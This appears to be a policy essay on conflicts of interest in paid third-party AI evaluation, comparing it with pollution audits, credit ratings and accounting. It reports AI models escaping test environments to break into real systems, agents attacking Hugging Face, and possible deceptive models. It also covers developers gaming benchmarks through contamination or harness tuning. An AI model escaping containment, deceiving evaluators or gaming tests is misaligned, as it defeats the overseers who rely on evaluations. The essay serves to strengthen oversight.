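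Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

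Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is a modest effect, but the reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters. That makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants far above the limit had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The trial can't show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because no group of plants received only one of them. Random assignment may have mattered most, because a plant could no longer replace a strict auditor. But repeat measurements alone might have made auditors report honestly, even if the plants had continued to pay them. The fee may also have helped, because the researchers set it high enough for auditors to measure pollution properly and still make a modest profit. Plants buying audits in the ordinary market often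 seem to have paid too little for that.

Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some hint of its effect. But by then, auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. Testing every combination of the four changes in the table would have required 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

The trial is strong evidence that audits can go badly wrong when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. It is weaker evidence for pooling fees alone, because the reform also included rechecks of the auditors' work. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the reform's benefit AI developers would get if they paid into a common fund but nobody rechecked the evaluators' work.

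Some of the reform would also be hard to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could check an audit by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. But two competent teams studying whether a model deceives its developers may honestly disagree, so a fund that paid for accuracy would first have to know the right answer. It could know the answer for faults it had planted itself, but not for the faults that matter most.

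### Evidence from credit ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell these ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they started charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came from bonds whose issuers would probably pay large fees or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

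Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. S&P may have been too harsh before, or issuers may have given it better information once it worked for them. The second possibility matters for AI because a developer may well show more to an evaluator it has hired than to one it hasn't. The study also covers only one change at one agency.

Competition between paid evaluators may make their assessments less reliable. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch, which became a serious rival from the late 1990s, gained market share. Those ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. A likely reason is that issuers unhappy with their ratings could now turn to Fitch.

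Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang challenged this in a 2015 reexamination, arguing that the pattern is explained by other differences between the industries where Fitch grew most and the rest. Han Xia found the opposite effect for a different kind of competitor in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014). S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, started rating the same company.

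Perhaps a newcomer's effect depends on who pays it. Fathom wants licensed evaluators to compete for developers' business, and if Becker and Milbourn are right, that competition could make them more lenient unless somebody checks their work. An evaluator like METR, which the developer doesn't pay, might instead have the effect Egan-Jones had and make paid evaluators more careful. But nobody could compare METR with Accenture unless both answered some of the same questions about Anthropic's models.

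Drug trials resemble AI evaluation more than credit ratings do, because researchers have a lot of freedom in what they test and how. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), that manufacturer-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Some of it could be innocent, since companies may sponsor large trials only of drugs they already expect to work. The rest probably comes from choices that look defensible individually, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival.

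### Enron and the case for paid auditors

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is the usual example of what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor, and Koivula and Tlaie use it to support their plan for a pooled fund. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron, an energy company, paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts and losses, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

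That February, Andersen's partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but thought the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it.

A firm-wide limit on fee dependence would not have prevented this. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account in Houston depended on them far more. Similarly, a company like Accenture could lose Anthropic's fees without much harm, but the loss might hurt the manager in charge of the Anthropic contract.

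But Andersen's collapse also supports the other side, because an auditor with thousands of clients has much more to lose from one scandal than it can earn from one client. Andersen lost most of its clients within months and stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

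Some research suggests that higher fees do not make auditors more lenient. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam, examined 1,158 American companies in financial distress. Auditors are supposed to warn investors when a company may not survive another year, even though the company would strongly prefer that they didn't. Auditors that earned more from a client, for auditing or for other services, were no less likely to give this warning. DeFond and his colleagues concluded that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

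Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan tried to separate those two fears in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (2012). They studied ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, which had failed to report a huge fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Investors in Japan rarely sued auditors at the time, so clients had little reason to care whether their auditor could pay damages. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients still left after regulators suspended it in 2006. Evidently many companies will pay an auditor only if others trust it.

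These findings are compatible with the Gujarat trial because the fourth premise differs between the two settings. When a company goes bankrupt, everyone can see whether its auditor gave a warning. Before the trial, hardly anyone in Gujarat went back to measure a plant's smoke, so an auditor who reported a false reading faced almost no consequences. Likewise, in the example of the $80 million evaluator, a good reputation is worth protecting only if somebody might notice a lapse.

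### What AI evaluators stand to lose

AI evaluators have reputations to protect. METR's donors, and the journalists who call it first, value it because they think it is honest, and METR would struggle to win them back after a scandal. This risk probably restrains METR more than it would restrain a consultancy whose evaluation work is a tiny part of its business.

Market pressure may do less to keep AI evaluators strict than it does for financial auditors. A company pays for a respected auditor because investors will then lend to it at lower rates. An AI developer would gain similarly from hiring a respected evaluator if businesses, insurers or regulators trusted some evaluators more than others, but few of them seem to choose a model on that basis yet. Without that pressure, a developer could pick the more lenient of two evaluators and lose very little.

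Reputation also depends on mistakes coming to light. Some do, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and people could ask what earlier tests had missed. But an evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe will usually go undetected. If the model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the evaluator's error stays hidden 98% of the time. The mistakes that do come to light could cause severe harm, and punishing the evaluator afterward would do little to make up for it.

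Liability looks weaker still. American investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in a share offering, but someone harmed by an AI model has no equally established way to sue the organisation that tested it. They would probably have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and that a better report would have prevented the harm. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the government revoke an evaluator's licence.

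Credit rating agencies show how long it can take to hold an evaluator liable. For decades they argued in American courts that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In 2015, seven years after the 2008 financial crisis, S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities before the crisis.

More liability would have drawbacks as well as benefits. An evaluator with 40 staff and no large reserves could go bankrupt from one lawsuit, even if it won, and might respond by refusing to test the riskiest models or filling its reports with disclaimers. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends legal protection for evaluators who work in good faith and follow established best practice, without creating situations in which nobody is liable. Careless evaluators could still be held liable under such a rule, provided that the best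 practice had been written down.

### Rules for independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked developers to hire several "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It appeared on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, and its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to The Straits Times, the signatories' minimum conditions were that developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that none of the evaluator's pay or other rewards should depend on its findings.

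The letter does not ask evaluators to refuse ordinary fees, so Anthropic could pay Accenture and still meet the third condition. The second condition is more of a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found something alarming in a Claude model, their report could hurt a product that their colleagues rely on and help customers adopt. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

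A ban on payment by result is easy to obey but probably achieves little alone. In Gujarat, a plant that liked an auditor's reading could hire the auditor again the next year, so auditors had a reason to report favourable readings even without a bonus for each one. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same point about AI, where firms can reward evaluators with continued access as well as continued fees.

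The AEF-1 standard relies more on disclosure. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They may not accept payment that depends on the result, and they should choose their own methods instead of checking the developer's. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum behind the standard, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and says that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. So evaluators largely wrote the rules for their own profession, as accountants did for most of the twentieth century.

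Disclosures can reveal ties that no rule about fees would cover. METR disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are difficult to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

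*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that disclosure makes bias more visible and easier to manage. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that it can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), they asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration. Regulators who read evaluations for a living might do better than the guessers, but most of the public would not.

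*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the strictest of these rules. The people who lead an audit should hold no direct shares in the developer, and anyone else who works on it should disclose theirs. Staff should have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and no single client should provide a large share of their income.

The last rule is awkward for AI. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with four developers as clients would have to earn at least 40% of its income elsewhere under the 15% limit, or at least 60% under the 10% limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the limit may need to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator could stay under the limit by also working for banks or hospitals that use AI, but this would take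 its experts away from the most dangerous models.

The paper forbids payment by the developer only for its more demanding audits. It describes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly what the company provides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mainly evidence it gathers itself over several months | $1 million or more |
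| 3 | Full information about the company's activities, over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Evidence that would expose even a determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

From the third level up, someone other than the developer must pay. But the paper says the third level is very difficult at present and the fourth is infeasible, so this rule would not yet apply to the audits developers are buying. It does describe research on other ways of paying as urgent, and calls for progress by the end of 2026.

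One alternative it discusses is having insurers pay the evaluator. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if the evaluator overlooks a fault, so it has a good reason to want an accurate evaluation. This works best for ordinary accidents. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the insurer bears only 1% of the harm and would pay for much less testing than the public would want.

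### What a direct comparison would need

No study seems to have compared paid AI evaluations with unpaid ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* says there is little empirical evidence from any industry about alternatives to having the audited company pay, and it recommends no particular model for AI. The case against having developers pay evaluators therefore depends on how closely AI evaluation resembles pollution audits and bond ratings.

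One obstacle is that contract terms aren't public, so Adan and colleagues had to judge the independence of evaluation projects from outward signs. Even with the contracts, a researcher would struggle to isolate the effect of payment, because paid and unpaid evaluations differ in almost everything else, including access, staff and questions. METR takes no fee and has publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's risk report, but it might have done the same if it had been paid. There are also very few evaluations to compare. If five of ten paid reports were too lenient and only two of ten unpaid ones were, the difference could easily be due to chance.

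A foundation could learn more by running an experiment. It would plant faults in a set of models, so that it knew what evaluators should find, and assign evaluators to the models at random. Developers would pay half of the evaluators and the foundation would pay the rest. Developers would have to remain free to choose whom they hired next, because the experiment is meant to measure whether evaluators soften their findings to get hired again. The foundation would then count how many faults each evaluator found and how many it published.

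It should vary access in the same way. Half the evaluators in each group would have a contract guaranteeing access to the next model, and the others would depend on the developer's goodwill. If evaluators without a guarantee were just as lenient when the foundation paid them, then paying through a pool would solve less than its supporters hope, and a legal right of access might help more.

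## When one evaluator serves several developers

An evaluator with several clients can better afford to lose one. In the earlier example, softening a report for a developer that bought two of the evaluator's eight engagements paid off if the chance of exposure was below 5%. If the developer bought only one of the eight, softening the report would pay off only if that chance was below 2.5%.

Working for several developers also lets an evaluator compare them. For its first industry-wide risk report, METR tested four developers' internal models, read the models' reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside each company. None of the four could have done this itself, because its rivals would have been very unlikely to show it their unreleased models. An evaluator that finds a weakness at one company can also look for it at the others.

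An evaluator that serves rival developers might let one developer's secrets reach another. It might do other business with some of them, or its staff and donors might have closer ties to one than to the rest. A single mistake by the evaluator can affect all its clients at once.

### Confidentiality between rivals

An embedded evaluator may learn when a developer plans to release its next model, which training methods work and where its safeguards fail. This information can reach a competitor even if nobody shares a document. A researcher who has seen a method succeed at one company might reveal it through the questions they ask at another, or might take a job there.

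Published comparisons can also reveal confidential results. If a report gives the average score of two developers, each can use its own score to work out the other's. With four developers, each learns only the average of the other three. METR wrote a separate private report for each company and let each approve which of its non-public evidence would appear in the public report, though none had editorial control.

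An evaluator can assign a separate team to each developer, but teams of six at four developers would take 24 researchers, about half of METR's staff. Separate teams also lose much of the benefit of comparison, because nobody sees more than one company. As a compromise, the teams could run the same tests and pass only the results to a small central group, but that group might not notice if one developer's low score came from a badly built harness.

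Secure testing can protect developers' secrets without the evaluator having to split its staff between them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google system for mathematical research, describes testing the system on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to write. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work.

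An evaluator can test one developer's system on material that belongs to a rival. But the system presumably ran on Google's computers, so Epoch AI still had to trust Google not to look at the material. The score also isn't fully comparable with earlier scores, because Epoch AI normally tests models in its own harness, which limits how many tokens they can use.

Evaluators who study a company's training or safety practices need to see its secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, at the developer's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It also suggests having an AI model summarise material that the developer can't share directly. This would be a problem if the evaluator was testing whether that same model deceives people, because the summaries themselves might be deceptive.

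A waiting period stops a researcher from going straight from one developer to its competitor. If each researcher spends 12 months at a developer and then waits three months before starting at the next, an evaluator would need 7.5 researchers to keep six posts filled, although those waiting could build tests or study public models. Three months is long enough for most release dates to become public, but a good training method could stay valuable for years.

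None of these measures helps much if a rival controls the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. This has some practical relevance because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now studies OpenAI's models during training. A minority investor wouldn't normally see a client's data, but OpenAI would have good reason to insist that the contract prohibit it.

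### Other business with the same clients

Accenture profits when businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it fails the open letter's condition on other commercial business. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help large organisations use Claude, and their staff training programme was part of that deal.

An evaluator's other business could matter more than its evaluation fee. Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture earned $200 million a year from evaluating Claude and $1 billion from helping customers use it, with a 10% profit margin on both. If an alarming report reduced its revenue from helping customers by a fifth, Accenture would lose $20 million in profit, as much as if Anthropic cancelled the whole evaluation contract. A limit on evaluation fees alone could therefore miss most of the conflict of interest.

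Accenture could keep the managers who sell Claude services away from draft reports and base the evaluators' bonuses only on the quality of their evaluations. This would protect the evaluators from their colleagues, but Accenture's top executives would still gain from both businesses.

Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, announced the same month. If it earned similar amounts from every developer's products, it would have little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it would still have a reason to avoid any finding that made customers wary of AI in general.

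Selling training data creates a more direct conflict of interest. If an evaluator sells a developer practice problems that resemble its tests, the developer's models will score higher even if they are no better at anything else. The evaluator would be profiting from a sale that makes its own tests less meaningful.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI faced a similar conflict because it sold the test itself. It announced the benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but it did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI also owned most of the problems and could see them.

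Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly.

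Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell them.

Epoch AI's main defence was that OpenAI had promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems. The promise was only a "verbal agreement", according to Epoch AI's reply in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

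A developer that promises not to train on a test could still try several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, or adjust its harness until the score improved. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power.

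The withheld solutions later made a better check possible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on the rest:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

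If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better in the first column. It did in the easier tiers but not in the hardest one, and neither difference is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, nobody could confidently distinguish an advantage of less than about 15 percentage points from chance.

Epoch AI has since changed its policy. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equitable access and tell contributors who was paying.

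A newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems follows these rules. Each problem comes with a program that checks solutions, and anyone can buy access to these programs. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer could let its model make thousands of attempts and keep whichever one passed, but this matters less than in an ordinary test, because a correct solution to an unsolved problem is a discovery however many attempts it took.

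Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants, and its funding page also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having more clients would not have prevented the original dispute, which was about one developer having rights over the test that its competitors lacked.

### Shares, friends and donors

An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer, have worked there or hope to work there. These ties matter more when an evaluator covers several developers, because staff rarely have equal ties to each one. A researcher with ten friends at Anthropic and none at Meta might unintentionally interpret the same ambiguous evidence more generously for Anthropic.

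David Sacks and other critics of METR suspect something like this because of the group's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has responded that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reported. That policy addresses payment by Anthropic, but not money from Anthropic investors who aren't executives, and it doesn't address friendships. METR handles friendships separately, by disclosing in each assessment any conflicts it couldn't remove.

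Sacks has interests and views of his own, though they don't make him wrong about METR's ties. He was President Trump's AI adviser until May 2026 and is a venture capitalist whose past investments include SpaceX, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. SpaceX's AI business competes with Anthropic. Sacks also thinks fears about AI are overblown, whereas METR works on the assumption that the risks deserve serious study.

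The most specific allegation came in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

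A foundation can have a conflict of interest even if its founder doesn't profit. If it held $500 million of a developer's shares, a report that lowered their value by 2% would cost it $10 million in potential grants. An evaluator that relied on its grants might worry about this even if the foundation never mentioned it. METR could largely settle the question by publishing what its biggest donors own in AI companies.

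Epoch AI discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It therefore gains a little when the industry does well, but has less reason to favour one developer than if it held shares in only that company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would usually have a conflict. AEF-1 is looser because, according to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Pending offers may be the most serious gap, because a developer could offer an evaluator several times their salary during an evaluation.

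Applying the accountants' rules to everyone would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. An evaluator could instead keep people with close ties to a developer off the team evaluating it, which is easier if the evaluator has other clients to assign them to. It could also remove developers' names from transcripts before anyone scored them, though experienced researchers might still guess the model from its style.

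### Irregular and shared failure

Irregular is a security company that tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In 2026, four of its clients, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, each disclosed that its models had broken into real systems outside the test environment during tests. The models' instructions described a closed simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

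Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Irregular said that the same problem had affected Anthropic's tests and that no model had escaped from a secure environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the controls meant to isolate the tests hadn't been configured and that the company fixed the error the same day (*Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which suggests that Irregular may not have been solely responsible.

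Four developers seemed to have lost control of their models independently, which would have been strong evidence that the models were becoming hard to contain. Irregular then confirmed that the incidents were all part of one problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this made the incidents weaker evidence that the models were becoming hard to contain and stronger evidence of poor checks on a supplier.

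Sharing an evaluator makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of missing a certain fault. If four developers use four evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is one in 160,000. If the developers share one evaluator whose method either works on all their models or on none, the chance that the fault is missed in all four is 5%. But correcting the shared evaluator's method protects all four developers.

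That correction helps only if the evaluator tells its clients quickly. Google's incidents happened in May, but Irregular told the developers in late July. The public learned about the incidents in stages, from Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July to Google's on 18 September. Confidentiality could slow such warnings, because an evaluator can't freely tell Google what Meta's model did. But it can describe a fault in its own test environment without naming anyone, so contracts could require it to warn every client within a few days.

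Errors in a test can go unnoticed for longer than a break-in, which leaves evidence. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Developers had been reporting scores on the faulty version since 2024. A shared blind spot in a test for deception would be worse, because there is no answer key to recheck.

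### Five equal clients and one ranking

Suppose five developers each pay an evaluator $4 million a year, a fifth of its income, and it publishes a ranking of how safe their models are. Because they all pay the same amount, the evaluator has no largest customer to favour. It also can't please all five, because moving one developer up the ranking moves another down.

The five developers may not be equally likely to leave, though. The one ranked last has the most reason to cancel, so the evaluator might be tempted to rank a loyal client below one that was threatening to leave. Collecting next year's fees before publishing this year's ranking would reduce that temptation.

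All five developers would also like good scores. The evaluator could rank them correctly and still be too lenient with all of them, and a reader who saw only the ranking wouldn't know if even the top developer was unsafe. The evaluator might also be harsher on a sixth developer that paid nothing. The ranking should therefore include developers that don't pay, where possible, and show whether each developer met a fixed standard.

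Charging every developer the same fee does not remove an evaluator's other reasons to favor one of them. If the evaluator also sold advice on how to improve a developer's position, the developer that bought the most advice would become its most valuable client. Its researchers might also have friends at a developer, and its donors might own shares in one.

An evaluator could hide favouritism in small scoring choices. Suppose developer A scores 90 for preventing biological misuse and 60 for preventing cyberattacks, while B scores 70 and 78. If the two tests count equally, A wins by 75 to 74. If cyberattacks count for 60% of the total, B wins by 74.8 to 72. Either weighting is easy to defend, so the evaluator should publish its weights before it sees any results.

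Confidentiality is harder to maintain with five clients, because each will want to know why it scored below a competitor, and a full answer might reveal what the competitor does better. The evaluator could explain each developer's own score in private without disclosing the others' methods.

The risk of shared failure is also greatest here, since all five developers would depend on the same tests and would probably train their models to do well on them. A second evaluator with different tests and separate funding could recheck part of the ranking each year. If the two evaluators disagreed about which developer ranked first, readers would at least know not to rely much on the order.

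## Whether a long commitment protects independence

A contract that the client can't cancel might protect an evaluator much as having several clients does. If a developer has promised five years of work, it can't take that work away after a harsh report, so the evaluator has less reason to soften the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC that an auditor with unfavourable findings has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" A binding contract removes that worry until it expires.

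A long commitment can also weaken independence. Five years is long enough for evaluators to become friends with the people they evaluate and to start sharing their assumptions about what is safe. The contract also eventually comes up for renewal, and a five-year renewal is worth much more to the evaluators than a one-year renewal.

Accountants have argued about both points for decades, and they have far more data than anyone studying AI evaluation.

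### How future income affects an auditor

In *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981), the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor might care about keeping a particular client. The auditor spends a lot of time in the first year learning how the client's business works. After that, it can do the audit more cheaply than a newcomer could, and switching would cause the client some trouble and expense. The auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the audit costs and still keep the client, but it loses this extra income if it reports something that makes the client leave.

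Audit firms often did a new client's first audit at a loss, and American regulators worried that this made the firm dependent on the client until it had earned the money back. DeAngelo disagreed, arguing that by the time the auditor finds a problem, it has already spent the money, so only the income it still expects can affect whether it reports the problem. By the same reasoning, a free pilot doesn't compromise an AI evaluator, but the hope of a large contract afterwards might.

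DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. A long relationship could raise the chance of discovery but lower the chance of reporting. In an invented example, a new evaluator finds 50% of serious faults and reports 90% of those, so readers learn of 45%. After five years it finds 70% but reports only 60% of those, so readers learn of 42%.

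### What a five-year contract protects

Suppose one developer orders four of the hypothetical evaluator's eight engagements a year. Those four bring in $8 million a year above the cost of the work, and an adverse finding carries a 25% chance of losing the developer for good. If the two sign a new contract each year, the developer can leave soon after any finding. Over five years, the evaluator has $40 million at risk, so an adverse finding has an expected cost of $10 million.

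Now suppose the developer signs for five years and can't cancel. A finding at the end of year one can't affect the income from years two to five. Of the next five years, only year six is at risk, so the expected loss is 25% of $8 million, or $2 million. It rises each year after that:

| Finding delivered at the end of | Income at risk over the next five years | Expected loss | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
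|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | $8 million | $2 million | 2.5% |
| Year two | $16 million | $4 million | 5% |
| Year three | $24 million | $6 million | 7.5% |
| Year four | $32 million | $8 million | 10% |
| Year five | $40 million | $10 million | 12.5% |

The last column assumes that an evaluator exposed for softening a report would lose all its clients, worth $80 million over five years. The developer must therefore be able to end the contract for proven dishonesty.

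The contract protects the evaluator less each year because it covers only the years left in it. Each remaining year reduces the expected loss by $2 million. At the end of year five, no years remain, and the evaluator is as exposed as it would be under yearly contracts. A developer that understood this could schedule its most sensitive assessments for the final year.

The final year could even be worse than a yearly contract. The example assumes that a developer that leaves never comes back. If the developer would reconsider the evaluator each year, an evaluator on yearly contracts risks only about $8 million, for an expected loss of $2 million. But an evaluator that loses a five-year renewal to a rival is shut out for all five years, so its expected loss is still $10 million.

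The two sides could stagger the terms by splitting the work into five equal contracts, with one expiring each year. The evaluator would then always have $24 million at risk and an expected loss of $6 million. That expected loss is the average of the five losses in the table, so staggering spreads the pressure evenly without reducing it.

Whether staggering contracts helps depends on how likely a softened report is to be exposed. At a 9% chance of exposure, an evaluator gains from softening a report in the last two years of a single contract but never under staggered contracts. At 6%, it gains in the last three years of a single contract and in every year under staggered contracts. Staggering therefore works best when someone already checks the reports fairly often.

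The pressure is lower if a third party, such as a fund administrator, decides on renewal. The developer could still complain about an evaluator, but if that raised the chance of losing the renewal by only 5 percentage points, the expected loss in year five would be $2 million instead of $10 million. The administrator could also have a second team recheck reports. If rechecks exposed 30% of softened reports and the administrator refused to renew those contracts, softening a report in year five would cost the evaluator $12 million on average. This works only if the administrator is neutral, because one that wanted alarming reports could bias evaluators in the other direction.

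Another option is a long contract that can't be renewed. The head of GAO serves for 15 years and can't be reappointed, so they have no reason to please Congress to win a second term. An evaluator on its last contract would be in a similar position, although its staff might start thinking about jobs at the developer.

### Evidence from auditor tenure

Studies of financial audits often find that new auditors do worse. In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (2002), Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan looked at American companies that went bankrupt in the late 1990s and found that auditors were more likely to have missed the warning signs, or failed to report them, in their early years with a client. In *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (2003), James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer found that companies with long-serving auditors reported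 less extreme accounting adjustments.

In these studies, some of the apparent effect of a new auditor may come from the type of company that changes auditors, not from the change itself. Companies in trouble change auditors more often, and auditors drop clients they distrust.

Other studies have found harm from long relationships. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang's *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (2018) found that errors in company accounts took longer to come to light when the auditor had been there longer. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett's *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006) examined individual audit partners, rather than firms, in Australia. It found that partners who had served a struggling client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might fail.

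Factory inspections show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions. Inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally visited before, and also when the factory paid for the inspection. Some factories may have fixed problems between visits, but that doesn't obviously explain why inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

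Perhaps an organisation's accumulated knowledge helps while personal ties do harm. American law roughly reflects this view. It requires the lead audit partner to step down after five years but lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. An AI evaluator could keep a five-year contract but change the researchers who lead the work.

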